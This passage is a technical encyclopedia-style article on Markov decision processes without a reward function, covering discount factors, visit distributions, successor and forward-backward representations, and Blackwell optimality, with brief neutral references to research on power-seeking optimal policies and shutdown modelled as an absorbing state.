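# Decision processes without a reward function: discount factors and optimal policies in unknown environments

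## What a decision process without a reward function is

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. It came out of operations research in the 1950s and is now the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and observing the results. The decision maker, or agent, starts in a state and picks an action. It then moves to a next state, partly by chance, and receives a number called the reward. The usual aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time.

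An MDP has five components. S is a set of states and A is a set of actions, both usually finite. The transition function T, also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The reward function R assigns a number to each state or, in many papers, to each pair of state and action. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The process is called "Markov" because the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached the current state.

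A rewardless decision process is a decision process with the reward function R removed. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man without its score. The maze and the ghosts are still there, and a player caught by a ghost still ends up in a "game over" state. One can ask which parts of the maze the player can reach, how soon, and which moves the player can never undo, but not whether the player is doing well.

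Removing the reward function is different from setting the reward to zero in every state. A zero reward still gives an objective, under which every policy is optimal, whereas without a reward function "optimal" is not yet defined.

### Names and notation

A decision process without a reward function has no standard name. Turner and colleagues call it a rewardless MDP and use it to study what optimal behaviour has in common across many possible rewards. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) call it a "controlled Markov process" in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, where it is the environment in which a designer tries to express a task as a reward. *Predictable MDP Abstraction for Unsupervised Model-Based RL* (2023) uses the same term for an environment that an agent learns to predict before it receives any tasks.

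Abbeel and Ng (2004) use the notation MDP\R, "MDP without R", in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted a learner to pick up highway driving by watching an expert, because they doubted they could write down a reward function for driving well. Later work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, still uses the symbol, and a recent survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), applies it to the training of language models. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, instead use it to study what happens when an agent optimises a proxy in place of a true reward that nobody has written down. The term "reward-free MDP" is also common in the literature on exploration. In *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2023), for example, the agent learns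 to spread its visits as evenly as it can, with no outside reward.

Terminology varies between these papers, and the treatment of γ varies even more. *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework* (2020) points out in a footnote that "controlled Markov process" sometimes means an ordinary MDP, including the reward. Abbeel and Ng delete only the reward, so their MDP\R is (S, A, T, γ, D), where D is the distribution of the starting state. *Stochastic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses MDP\R for S, A and T alone. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) uses a fixed number of steps H and no γ.

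Turner and colleagues leave γ out of the definition and treat it as a variable that ranges from 0 to 1. This is convenient for studying the effect of γ, because changing it then changes only how the same environment is valued, and one can ask which policies remain optimal. If γ were part of the definition, changing it would give a different environment.

### Policies, value and the effective horizon

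A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind assigns one action to each state and never changes; with 10 states and 2 actions there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such policies. More general policies randomise, or depend on the time or the whole history. Defining a policy doesn't require a reward. Once the policy is fixed, the decision process becomes an ordinary Markov chain, a random sequence of states with no choices left to make.

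Reward comes in when one wants to rank policies. The value of a policy π from a state s is the expected discounted sum

V(π, s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], where s₀ = s,

and E averages over the chance in T and in the policy itself. A policy is optimal, for a given R and γ, if no other policy has a higher value from any state. In a finite MDP with γ below 1, at least one policy of the simplest kind always meets this condition.

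Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or walk ten steps to a reward of 5, and there are no other rewards. With a discount factor of γ, the first option is worth 1 and the second is worth 5γ¹⁰. At γ = 0.5, the second is worth about 0.005, so the agent takes the 1. It walks to the larger reward only if γ is above about 0.85, for example at 0.9 or 0.99.

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is a common measure of how far ahead a discounted sum reaches. It equals the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …, so it is also the number of undiscounted steps with the same total weight. With this in mind, Abbeel and Ng used γ = 0.99 for a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, which makes the horizon roughly the width of the grid.

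Steps beyond the effective horizon still carry weight. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry only about 63% of the total. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) show how to calculate a cut-off in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*. If no reward exceeds r_max in size, everything from step τ onwards contributes at most γ^τ · r_max/(1−γ), so one can solve for the τ at which this bound falls below any chosen tolerance. The last column below gives this τ for r_max = 1 and a tolerance of 0.01.

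| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Value now of a reward of 5, ten steps away | Steps after which the rest is worth at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.005 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.74 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.52 | 917 |

When the number of steps is fixed at H and there is no γ, the best action generally depends on how much time is left. Dewanto and Gallagher give the example of a basketball shot from beyond half court, which makes sense only in the final seconds. With a constant γ and no deadline, the agent faces the same problem from a given state whenever it arrives there, so the policy doesn't have to depend on time.

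### What the discount factor stands for

The formula for value does not determine what γ means. In the most familiar interpretation, γ expresses a preference for earlier reward, so one unit of reward t steps from now is worth γᵗ units today. This corresponds to an interest rate of (1−γ)/γ per step, or about 11% at γ = 0.9 and 1% at γ = 0.99. Under this interpretation, γ is part of the objective, along with the reward function.

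It can equally be a fact about the environment. Take an agent that does not discount at all, in a process that ends after each step with probability 1−γ, whatever the agent does. Let N be the number of steps that take place. The process gets as far as step t only by surviving t chances to end, so

P(N > t) = γᵗ, and therefore

E[total reward before the end] = Σₜ P(N > t) · E[R(sₜ)] = Σₜ γᵗ E[R(sₜ)],

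which is the discounted value again (E[R(sₜ)] here is the expected reward at step t in the process without the random ending). The effective horizon is now simply the expected lifetime of the process. Dewanto and Gallagher, who take the identity from Puterman's 1994 textbook, add that it can misrepresent cases in which the ending depends on states or actions. A robot that can make its own shutdown more or less likely is such a case. Its shutdown belongs in the dynamics, as a state with no way out, and this is how Turner and colleagues model it.

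In many environments, though, nobody prefers early reward and nothing ends at random, so γ is a computational device. An undiscounted sum over an unlimited future may be infinite, and two policies with infinite value are hard to compare. With γ below 1, no value can exceed r_max/(1−γ). Discounting also makes the standard algorithms converge. Value iteration starts from a guess at the value of every state and repeatedly recomputes each one from the values of the states that can follow it. Every pass multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less. To guarantee a hundredfold reduction in error takes 7 passes at γ = 0.5, 44 at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99, which is one reason practitioners may prefer a lower γ than the problem seems to require. Dewanto and Gallagher call such a discount factor "artificial" and treat it as part of the solution method.

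The interpretation of γ matters when a result changes with its value. If γ is a time preference, two agents with different values of γ have different objectives, and neither need be wrong. If γ reflects the chance that the process ends, one can try to measure that chance. But if γ is artificial, and a policy is optimal at 0.9 but not at 0.99, the answer depends on a setting of the algorithm, which is a reason for concern. It is not always clear which interpretation a paper uses. Abel and colleagues assume that γ is part of the environment, but in the thought experiment that frames their paper, the designer may choose γ along with the reward.

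### Who lacks what

Whether a policy is optimal depends on the dynamics, the reward and γ. Any of these may be unknown, and it matters whether they are unknown to the agent or to the analyst. The agent acts inside the process, while the analyst studies it from outside as a theorist, a designer or an observer of the agent's behaviour. In *Bayesian learning of noisy Markov decision processes* (2012), for example, a statistician records the actions of a decision maker whose reward contains a random part that only the decision maker knows.

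The phrase "without a reward function" does not specify whether the agent or the analyst lacks the reward function, which makes some well-known results easy to misread. In Turner and colleagues' theorems, the agent has a reward function and acts optimally in an environment whose dynamics are fully known, so it has nothing left to learn. The analyst knows the environment but not the reward function, and asks which actions would be optimal under most reward functions, or how much value a state offers on average across them, a measure called POWER. Turner and colleagues' motivating case is a system that someone deploys in a known environment without knowing the exact form of its reward. They also note that the results do not depend on this uncertainty, because the results still apply when the analyst's probability distribution puts all its weight on a single reward function.

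The theorems therefore do not show that an agent with no goal would seek power, and they do not cover an agent that is still learning about its environment. Turner and colleagues restrict their results to optimal policies in finite MDPs. They note that learned policies are rarely optimal in high-dimensional environments, but they expect the main conclusions to generalise.

Reward-free exploration, in which an agent gathers data before it learns what the reward is, starts from nearly the opposite assumptions. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020), the agent does not know the dynamics. It explores for a number of episodes, each H steps long, and collects no reward. After the interaction ends, the agent receives a reward function, possibly one chosen to be as difficult as possible, and has to compute a near-optimal policy from the data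 it already has.

The two settings are very different in Pac-Man. In the first, the player knows the probability of each ghost's next move and plays for a score that the analyst cannot see. In the second, the player has no map or score and learns about ghosts by running into them. It can learn this way because every episode restarts the game.

Other work combines the unknowns differently. "Behavioural foundation models" are agents that train on trajectories without rewards and must then produce a good policy for whatever reward function applies later. Usually, the agent infers the task from a set of states labelled with their rewards. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) drops the labelled states, so the agent must discover the reward by trial and error after training. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) keeps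 the labelled states and includes a fixed γ in its reward-free MDP.

| Work | Dynamics | Reward | γ or horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Known to agent and analyst | Agent has it; analyst has at most a distribution over rewards | Analyst varies γ from 0 to 1 |
| Jin and colleagues | Agent lacks them | Agent lacks it until exploration is over | Fixed horizon H, no γ |
| Abbeel and Ng | Given to the learner | Learner lacks it and watches an expert | γ given |
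| Abel and colleagues | Designer may know them; learner has to find them out | Designer tries to write one that fits the task | γ part of the environment |
| Karwowski and colleagues | Available for planning | True reward unknown; agent optimises a proxy | γ given |
| *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* | Agent learns about them in training | Agent lacks it until after training | γ given |

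None of these settings requires anyone to infer γ. Outside theory, γ is often as hard to observe as the reward. An observer who sees an agent take the 1 and leave the distant 5 cannot tell from that choice alone whether the agent discounts steeply or gets little reward from what lies ten steps away.

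## Describing what each policy does before any goal is given

A policy's value depends on which states it takes the agent to and how much reward the agent gets there. A rewardless decision process lacks only the rewards, so one can calculate how often each policy visits each state and add a reward function later.

### Visit distributions

Let e(s) be a vector with one entry for each state in the environment, equal to 1 in the entry for s and 0 everywhere else. If sₜ is the agent's state at step t, then E[e(sₜ)] lists the probability of each state at that step. The visit distribution of a policy π from a state s is the discounted sum of these lists:

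f(γ) = Σₜ γᵗ E[e(sₜ)], where s₀ = s.

Each entry is the expected number of visits to one state, where a visit t steps from now counts as γᵗ. The agent is in exactly one state at every step, so the entries add up to the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). Many papers multiply f by 1−γ so that the entries add up to 1, and call the result an occupancy measure. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (2024) interprets it as the proportion of time the agent spends in each part of the environment, with earlier steps weighted more heavily.

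A reward function on states is also a vector, r, with one reward per state. The reward at step t is the inner product e(sₜ)·r, because multiplying by e(sₜ) picks out the entry for the current state. The value of the policy is then

V(π, s) = Σₜ γᵗ E[e(sₜ)·r] = (Σₜ γᵗ E[e(sₜ)])·r = f(γ)·r.

The vector r doesn't depend on time or chance, so it can be taken out of the sum. This leaves what the agent can do in f and what it should want in r, except that the discount factor γ is also in f. Turner and colleagues treat the set of visit distributions available from a state as the agent's options there.

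If rewards depend on actions as well as states, the same derivation works with visits to state-action pairs. It fails for objectives that are not a sum of rewards for individual visits, such as spreading visits as evenly as possible. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) addresses such objectives, for which the best policy may have to randomise.

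### An environment with two rooms

Turner and colleagues illustrate their definitions with an environment of eight states, in which each move has only one possible outcome. From the start state, the agent can move to a left room, a right room or a terminal state that it cannot leave. It can never return to the start state.

Each room has an entrance (L₀ on the left, R₀ on the right) and two inner states (L₁ and L₂ on the left, R₁ and R₂ on the right). From an entrance, the agent can go to either inner state of that room, and it can then move back and forth between the two. The rooms differ only in where the agent can stay. In the right room, it can stay in R₁ or R₂ indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay only in L₁, and if it goes to L₂ it must return to L₁ on the next step.

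| Starting state | What the agent does | Visit distribution | At γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Stays (no choice) | 1/(1−γ) on terminal | 10 |
| L₁ | Stays | 1/(1−γ) on L₁ | 10 |
| L₁ | Alternates with L₂ | 1/(1−γ²) on L₁, γ/(1−γ²) on L₂ | 5.26 and 4.74 |
| R₁ | Stays | 1/(1−γ) on R₁ | 10 |
| R₁ | Alternates with R₂ | 1/(1−γ²) on R₁, γ/(1−γ²) on R₂ | 5.26 and 4.74 |
| R₁ | Moves to R₂ and stays there | 1 on R₁, γ/(1−γ) on R₂ | 1 and 9 |

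There are 11 different visit distributions from the start state: one that ends in the terminal state, four that go left and six that go right. There are 96 policies that assign one move to each state, but most of them differ only in states that the agent never reaches.

Suppose now that R₁ has a reward of 1 and R₂ a reward of 2. Starting from R₁ with γ = 0.9, staying is worth 10, alternating is worth about 14.7, and moving to R₂ for good is worth 19. If the reward at R₂ drops to 0, these values become 10, about 5.26 and 1, which we can calculate from the same visit distributions without simulating the policies again.

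For a fixed policy, value is linear in the reward, so the values under two reward functions add up to the value under their sum. Optimal values do not generally add in this way, because the best policy may differ between reward functions. With a reward of 1 at R₁ alone, the most the agent can get starting from R₁ is 10, and with a reward of 1 at R₂ alone it is 9. With both rewards, the agent gets 10 whatever it does, rather than the sum of 19.

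### Policies that are never strictly best

An agent can ignore some visit distributions before anyone chooses a reward function. Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution non-dominated if, for some state reward r and some γ between 0 and 1, it has a strictly higher value than every other visit distribution from the same state. The rest are dominated. A dominated visit distribution can still tie for the best, but leaving it out never lowers the value the agent can achieve.

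Alternating between R₁ and R₂ is dominated. If R₁ has the higher reward, the agent does better to stay in R₁, and if R₂ has the higher reward, it does better to move there and stay. If the rewards are equal, all three options tie. In terms of visit distributions from R₁,

f(alternate) = [1/(1+γ)] · f(move to R₂ and stay) + [γ/(1+γ)] · f(stay in R₁).

The two weights add up to 1 and value is linear in f, so the value of alternating is always a weighted average of the other two values and cannot exceed the larger of them. At γ = 0.9 the weights are about 0.53 and 0.47, which give the 5.26 and 4.74 in the table.

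In the left room, the same back-and-forth movement is non-dominated. The agent cannot stay in L₂, so alternating is the only way to keep collecting its reward, and it is strictly best from L₁ whenever L₂ has a higher reward than L₁. Whether a visit distribution is dominated therefore depends on the available alternatives as well as the behaviour. Of the 11 visit distributions from the start state, five are non-dominated: going to the terminal state, settling in L₁, alternating on the left with L₂ first, settling in R₁ and settling in R₂.

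The definition also depends on which reward functions one allows. If the agent were rewarded for crossing from R₁ to R₂ or back, alternating would be strictly best. A reward function defined only on states cannot reward crossing itself, because the agent gets the same reward for being in R₁ however it arrived and whatever it does next.

### The polytope of occupancy measures

Rewards on actions require a finer count. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. For a starting distribution μ, these counts have to satisfy one equation for every state s′:

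Σₐ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ T(s′ | s, a) x(s, a).

The left side is the number of visits to s′. The right side adds the visits that come from starting there to the discounted arrivals from all states. *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls this equation the flow-conservation constraint, by analogy with a fluid that cannot appear from nowhere. For the agent that alternates from R₁ at γ = 0.9, the equation for R₂ is 4.74 = 0.9 × 5.26.

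Conversely, any non-negative x that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of some policy. Dividing x(s, a) by its sum over all actions in s gives the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. In states the agent never visits, the policy can take any action. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) uses the same correspondence for episodes of H steps, with a separate set of probabilities for each step in place of γ.

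Linear equations and inequalities confine x to a bounded region, so its possible values form a polytope, the general form of a polygon. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) traces this result for decision processes to work by Derman in 1970. A lemma in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) confirms that the corners of the polytope are exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. If a deterministic policy's measure were a mixture of two others, neither could include an action that the policy never takes, so both would have to come from that same policy. All other points in the polytope belong to policies that randomise.

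Finding an optimal policy is then a linear program that maximises the inner product of x and the reward over the polytope. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner, so a deterministic policy is enough for any ordinary reward.

Alternating on the right is deterministic, so it is a corner of the polytope of state–action measures, but it is never strictly best because Turner and colleagues' rewards depend only on the state. Adding up the counts over actions gives the state visits and flattens the polytope into a smaller one, where some corners end up in the middle of an edge. From R₁ at γ = 0.9, the possible state visits form a line segment from 10 visits to R₁ and none to R₂ at one end to 1 and 9 at the other, with alternation partway along. From L₁, the segment stops at 5.26 and 4.74, so alternation is an end point there.

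### The successor representation

All of this assumes that somebody knows the dynamics and can do the sums. An agent can also learn visit distributions from experience. Peter Dayan introduced the successor representation in 1993 as a matrix M in which the entry M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ from s under a given policy. Each row of M is thus a visit distribution, and there is one row for every starting state. If P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, then

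M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹,

and the product Mr gives the value of every state at once. Students of Markov chains knew the matrix before Dayan, as the fundamental matrix.

The agent can learn the visit distributions without knowing P. The visit distribution from s is one visit to s now plus γ times the visit distribution from the next state. After a move from s to s′, the agent can adjust row s a little towards e(s) + γ·(row s′). This is temporal-difference learning, a standard method for estimating values. *Accelerating Learning in Constructive Predictive Frameworks with the Successor Representation* (2018) notes that the main change is to replace the reward with a counter of visits.

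Dayan was interested in more than reusing M for new rewards. According to *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments* (2019), he argued that states should count as similar if similar futures follow from them. For example, two points on opposite sides of a wall are close on a map, but their rows in M may be very different.

M is specific to one policy, which limits its use with a new reward. Suppose an agent has learned M under a policy that, in either room, goes to the state numbered 1 and stays there. The agent is then given a reward function that is 1 at L₁, 100 at R₂ and 0 elsewhere. At γ = 0.9, the values computed from M are 9 at L₀ and 0 at R₀, because the old policy never reaches R₂ from R₀. If the agent picks the best move according to these values, it goes left from the start, although going right would be worth 100 times as much.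 To choose right, it would have to improve its policy at R₀, recompute the values and then improve the policy again.

*Successor Feature Sets* (2021) extends the idea across policies, so that one can get an optimal policy for a new reward directly from the representation. The paper computes this representation exactly, in small environments with known dynamics.

### Forward-backward representations

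*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduces the forward-backward (FB) representation, a leading method for building behavioural foundation models. The method is meant to learn, from experience in large environments, a description of what each policy does. Once a reward function is given, the agent should obtain a near-optimal policy with no further planning.

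The construction uses a family of policies π_z, one for each vector z of d numbers. It also uses two learned functions, F and B, which output vectors of the same length. Leaving aside a factor for how often each pair occurs in the training data, it works as follows:

1. For every z, training tries to make F(s, a, z)·B(s′, a′) equal to the expected discounted number of visits to (s′, a′), if the agent takes a in s and then follows π_z. F describes the future of a pair, and B describes how the agent can reach one.
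2. When a reward function r arrives, the agent sums B over all pairs, each multiplied by its reward. This gives a vector z_r.
3. Because value is linear in visits, F(s, a, z)·z_r is the value of taking a in s and then following π_z, under the reward r.
4. By definition, π_z picks the action with the largest F(s, a, z)·z. Setting z = z_r gives a policy that always picks the best action according to its own values. By a standard result on MDPs, such a policy is optimal.

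F and the policies are defined in terms of each other, but Touati and Ollivier prove that an exact solution exists in finite environments if d is large enough. A smaller d blurs the reward. In a maze with d = 25, their agent often stopped right next to its goal. In the video game Ms. Pacman, where the goals were 148 positions on the screen, success rose with d, and the best setting matched a method built specifically for reaching goals. FB can also handle tasks that such a method cannot, such as reaching the nearer of two targets.

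The required size of d is a serious problem. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that an exact FB representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of state and action. For the two-room environment, with three actions in each state, that means 24. With fewer dimensions, the error in the optimal values can be arbitrarily large for some reward functions. This is because some non-zero reward must then give z_r = 0, the same as no reward at all, and multiplying that reward by a thousand multiplies the error by a thousand. In an environment with continuous states, no finite d is enough, so "any reward" is an ideal that trained systems are not guaranteed to reach.

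Zheng and colleagues also tested whether training reaches the right answer, using an environment with three states and three actions, small enough to calculate the exact solution. After 100,000 training steps, FB still had an error of about 0.04 in its visit ratios. They then proposed a simpler variant, one-step FB, which learns the visits of the fixed policy that collected the data and improves on that policy once. Its errors fell below one in ten million within 40,000 steps. They acknowledge that the comparison is not quite equal, because a fixed policy is an easier target.

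The more informative test covered ten simulated domains of robot movement, navigation and manipulation, two of them with images as input. Zheng and colleagues ran each method with eight random seeds (four for images) and measured how well it did on new rewards without further training. One-step FB scored higher than FB in eight of the ten domains. It averaged 645 to FB's 246 on a four-legged robot, but 379 to FB's 400 on a two-legged walker. They report an average improvement of 1.4 times in the results and 24% in the abstract. The ten ratios do average about 1.4, but the average drops to about 1.2 without the four-legged robot and a robot arm called jaco. Other methods did much better than one-step FB in some domains. For example, HILP scored 30 on moving a single cube, where one-step FB scored 3.

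One-step FB gives up FB's theoretical guarantee of an optimal policy for every reward, and like the agent with the old M above, it can go left when it should go right. It still usually performs better than FB, which suggests that the guarantee currently contributes little to performance.

### Why γ cannot be changed afterwards

Training an FB representation requires choosing γ, although the reward can be given afterwards. Touati and Ollivier include γ in their definition of a reward-free MDP, and it appears in the equation used to train F and B. "Optimal for any reward" therefore means optimal at the γ used in training. If the 5 in the earlier choice between 1 now and 5 later is thirty steps away, it is worth 0.21 now at γ = 0.9 and 3.70 at γ = 0.99. A representation trained at 0.9 therefore leads the agent to take the 1, even if the user has 0.99 in mind.

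Rescaling does not help, because a visit distribution at one γ does not determine the visit distribution at another. Consider two policies that start in R₁. One alternates between R₁ and R₂ for ever. The other has a 10% chance at each step of moving to R₂, where it stays for good. The behaviours are quite different, yet at γ = 0.9 their visit distributions are identical:

| Policy from R₁ | Visits to R₁ and R₂ at γ = 0.9 | Visits to R₁ and R₂ at γ = 0.99 |
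|---|---|---|
| Alternates for ever | 5.26 and 4.74 | 50.3 and 49.7 |
| Moves with a 10% chance per step, then stays | 5.26 and 4.74 | 9.2 and 90.8 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the two policies have the same value under every state reward. At 0.99, with a reward of 1 at R₁ and 0 elsewhere, the first policy has more than five times the value of the second.

The complete successor representation M contains more information than a single row. Given M exactly, one can solve for the transition matrix, P = (I − M⁻¹)/γ, and rebuild M at any other γ. An exact FB representation would also allow this, but a compressed one has no such inverse. Even someone who recovered the dynamics would have to plan again for the new γ, which FB is supposed to avoid. In practice, a user who wants a different γ has to retrain.

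Small changes in γ matter most when it is close to 1. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that going from 0.990 to 0.991 raises the value of a constant stream of reward by more than 10%. Accuracy also becomes harder to achieve. Touati and Ollivier show that if the average error in the learned visits is at most ε, and no reward exceeds 1 in size, the policy loses at most 3ε/(1−γ), which is 30ε at γ = 0.9 and 300ε at γ = 0.99. The largest possible value also grows tenfold, so the relative loss is the same for a given ε. But the total number of visits that F and B have to reproduce grows from 10 to 100, so keeping ε the same requires ten times the relative precision.

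## How the discount factor changes which policies are optimal

Suppose an agent can reach a reward of 1 in one step or a reward of 2 in two steps, and gets nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of γ, the nearer reward is worth γ and the farther one 2γ². The agent should take the nearer reward if γ is below 1/2 and the farther one if γ is above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, both choices are optimal.

Larger environments can have several such switching points, and a policy may be optimal at low and high values of γ but not in between. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) give an example in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. One action pays 1 immediately and nothing more. Another pays 6 after one step and −8 after two, so its value is 6γ − 8γ², which exceeds 1 only when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. At lower values the 6 is discounted too heavily, and at higher values the −8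 is not discounted enough. They also prove that, in an environment with enough states, two policies can alternate as the optimal one any number of times, with the switches at any chosen values of γ.

### Why there are only finitely many switches

Take a finite process with a fixed reward vector r, and fix a policy with transition matrix P. As with the successor representation, the values of all states are

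V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r.

Cramer's rule, which solves linear equations with determinants, gives each entry of V as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. In the two-room environment, for example, if the reward is 1 at R₁ and 2 at R₂, starting at R₁ and alternating between the two has value (1 + 2γ)/(1 − γ²).

The difference between the values of two policies is then also a ratio of polynomials in γ. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere has finitely many roots, so from any state two policies tie either at every γ or at only finitely many values of γ. The policies' order cannot change between ties, because their values vary continuously with γ.

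David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. In outline, the proof runs as follows:

1. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies and finitely many states. Leaving out pairs of policies that always tie, there are finitely many values of γ at which some pair ties in some state.
2. Let γ̄ be the largest of these values below 1, or 0 if there are none.
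3. Pick any γ between γ̄ and 1, and take a deterministic policy that is optimal there.
4. For another policy to overtake it at a higher γ, the two would first have to tie, and there are no ties above γ̄. The policy is therefore optimal all the way up to 1.

Such a policy is called Blackwell-optimal. The proof relies on finiteness throughout, and the theorem can fail in environments with infinitely many states. It also holds the reward function r fixed, because changing r changes the polynomials and therefore changes γ̄.

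### Discounted, average and Blackwell optimality

A discount-optimal policy is best at one particular γ. An average-optimal policy has the highest long-run reward per step,

g = lim (1/T) E[ R(s₀) + R(s₁) + … + R(s_{T−1}) ] as T → ∞,

so no discount factor is involved. Every Blackwell-optimal policy is also average-optimal, but the converse is false, because anything the agent earns in a finite time disappears when divided by an ever larger T.

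A policy can be average-optimal without being optimal at any γ above 0. In the two-room environment with rewards of 1 at R₁ and 2 at R₂, two agents start in R₁. One moves to R₂ at once, the other moves with a 10% chance per step, and both stay in R₂ once they arrive. Both average 2 per step in the long run. But the slower agent spends ten steps in R₁ on average instead of one, and earns 1 less on each of the nine extra steps. The gap in discounted value is about 4.3 at γ = 0.9 and approaches 9 as γ approaches 1.

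Dewanto and Gallagher explain such cases with an expansion that goes back to Blackwell:

V = g/(1−γ) + h + e(γ), where e(γ) → 0 as γ → 1.

The term h, called the bias, measures how much a policy gains or loses before it settles down. Here h is −1 for the fast policy and −10 for the slow one, while g is 2 for both. Average optimality compares only g, so it ranks the two policies equally.

Two policies can have the same average reward and the same bias even when only one of them is Blackwell-optimal. Suppose one route to a final state without rewards gives a reward of 2 immediately, and another gives 1 immediately and 1 on the next step. Their values are 2 and 1 + γ. Both routes have an average reward of 0 and a bias of 2, but the first has a higher value at every γ below 1, so only it is Blackwell-optimal.

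Arthur Veinott proposed a series of criteria in 1969 to cover these cases, which become stricter as n increases. A policy is n-discount optimal if its advantage over any other policy, divided by (1−γ)ⁿ, never has a negative limit as γ approaches 1. Setting n = −1 gives average optimality, and n = 0 also takes the bias into account. The route with rewards 1 and 1 is behind by 1 − γ, so it passes at n = 0 and fails at n = 1. In a process with |S| states, n = |S| − 2 is always enough for Blackwell optimality. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for Sensitive Optimality and Blackwell Optimality in Stochastic Games*, show that a much smaller n, of the order of √|S|, is enough when moves are deterministic and rewards are small whole numbers.

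### The Blackwell discount factor

Blackwell's theorem guarantees that some discount factors are close enough to 1 but does not identify any. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor γ_bw as the smallest number such that, at every γ above it, the discount-optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. The proof above also shows that γ_bw exists and is below 1, since it cannot exceed γ̄. Anyone who knows γ_bw can find a Blackwell-optimal policy by using standard methods to solve one discounted problem with γ between γ_bw and 1.

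γ_bw can be higher than the discount factor from which a particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. In Grand-Clément and Petrik's example, the action that gives a reward of 1 immediately is the only Blackwell-optimal one, and it is optimal from γ = 1/2 upwards. But a third action is worth 8γ/3 − 16γ²/9, which peaks at 1 when γ = 3/4, so the two actions tie there. An algorithm run at 3/4 could return either, so γ_bw is 3/4 rather than 1/2. Earlier work often overlooked this difference. Dewanto and Gallagher, for instance, use the same symbol for the lower threshold.

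To be useful, γ_bw needs an upper bound that one can calculate without comparing all the policies. Grand-Clément and Petrik obtain one from number theory. They take the difference between two policies' values and multiply out the denominators, which leaves a polynomial in γ of degree at most N = 2|S| − 1. This polynomial always has a root at γ = 1. If all rewards and transition probabilities are fractions with a common denominator m, multiplying by a power of m makes every coefficient a whole number. Two different roots of such a polynomial cannot be arbitrarily close together, so no tie below 1 can be arbitrarily close to 1. The result is

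γ_bw < 1 − 1/(2 · N^(N/2+2) · (L+1)^N), with L = 2|S| · r∞ · m^(2|S|) · 4^|S|,

where r∞ is the largest numerator among the rewards, ignoring signs.

The bound is extremely loose, which makes the result more important for theory than for practice. A choice between a reward of 1 after one step and a reward of 2 after two steps needs five states: the start, a stop on the way to the 2, the two rewarded states and an end state. With m = 1 and r∞ = 2, the formula gives γ_bw < 1 − 5 × 10⁻⁴⁶, although the true value is 1/2. Value iteration at that discount factor would take about 10⁴⁶ passes to guarantee a hundredfold reduction in error. Linear programming can still solve the problem in polynomial time, because the number of digits needed to write γ grows only polynomially with problem size.

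Gaubert and colleagues improve the bound considerably. Grand-Clément and Petrik use a theorem about the distance between any two roots, but one only needs to know how close a root can be to 1. For environments in which each move has a certain outcome, with n states and whole-number rewards no larger than W in size, Gaubert and colleagues prove that

γ_bw ≤ 1 − 1/(24W · C(2n, n)),

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. In the five-state example this is 1 − 1/12,096, or about 0.9999.

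Such bounds can only improve so much. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) reviews environments with random transitions in which the effective horizon at γ_bw is of the order of 2^(n/3), which doubles with every three extra states. Average optimality alone can require a much shorter horizon. When transitions are deterministic, an effective horizon of 8Wn³, or 2,000 steps in the five-state example, is enough for every discount-optimal policy to be average-optimal.

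### When the reward or the dynamics are unknown

All these bounds on γ_bw assume that the rewards are limited in size and that the transition probabilities share a common denominator. Allamigeon and colleagues note that no bound is possible without some such assumption. Two small examples, one for rewards and one for dynamics, show why.

Change the opening choice so that the later reward is 1 + ε instead of 2. The agent should wait if

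(1+ε)γ² > γ, that is, if γ > 1/(1+ε).

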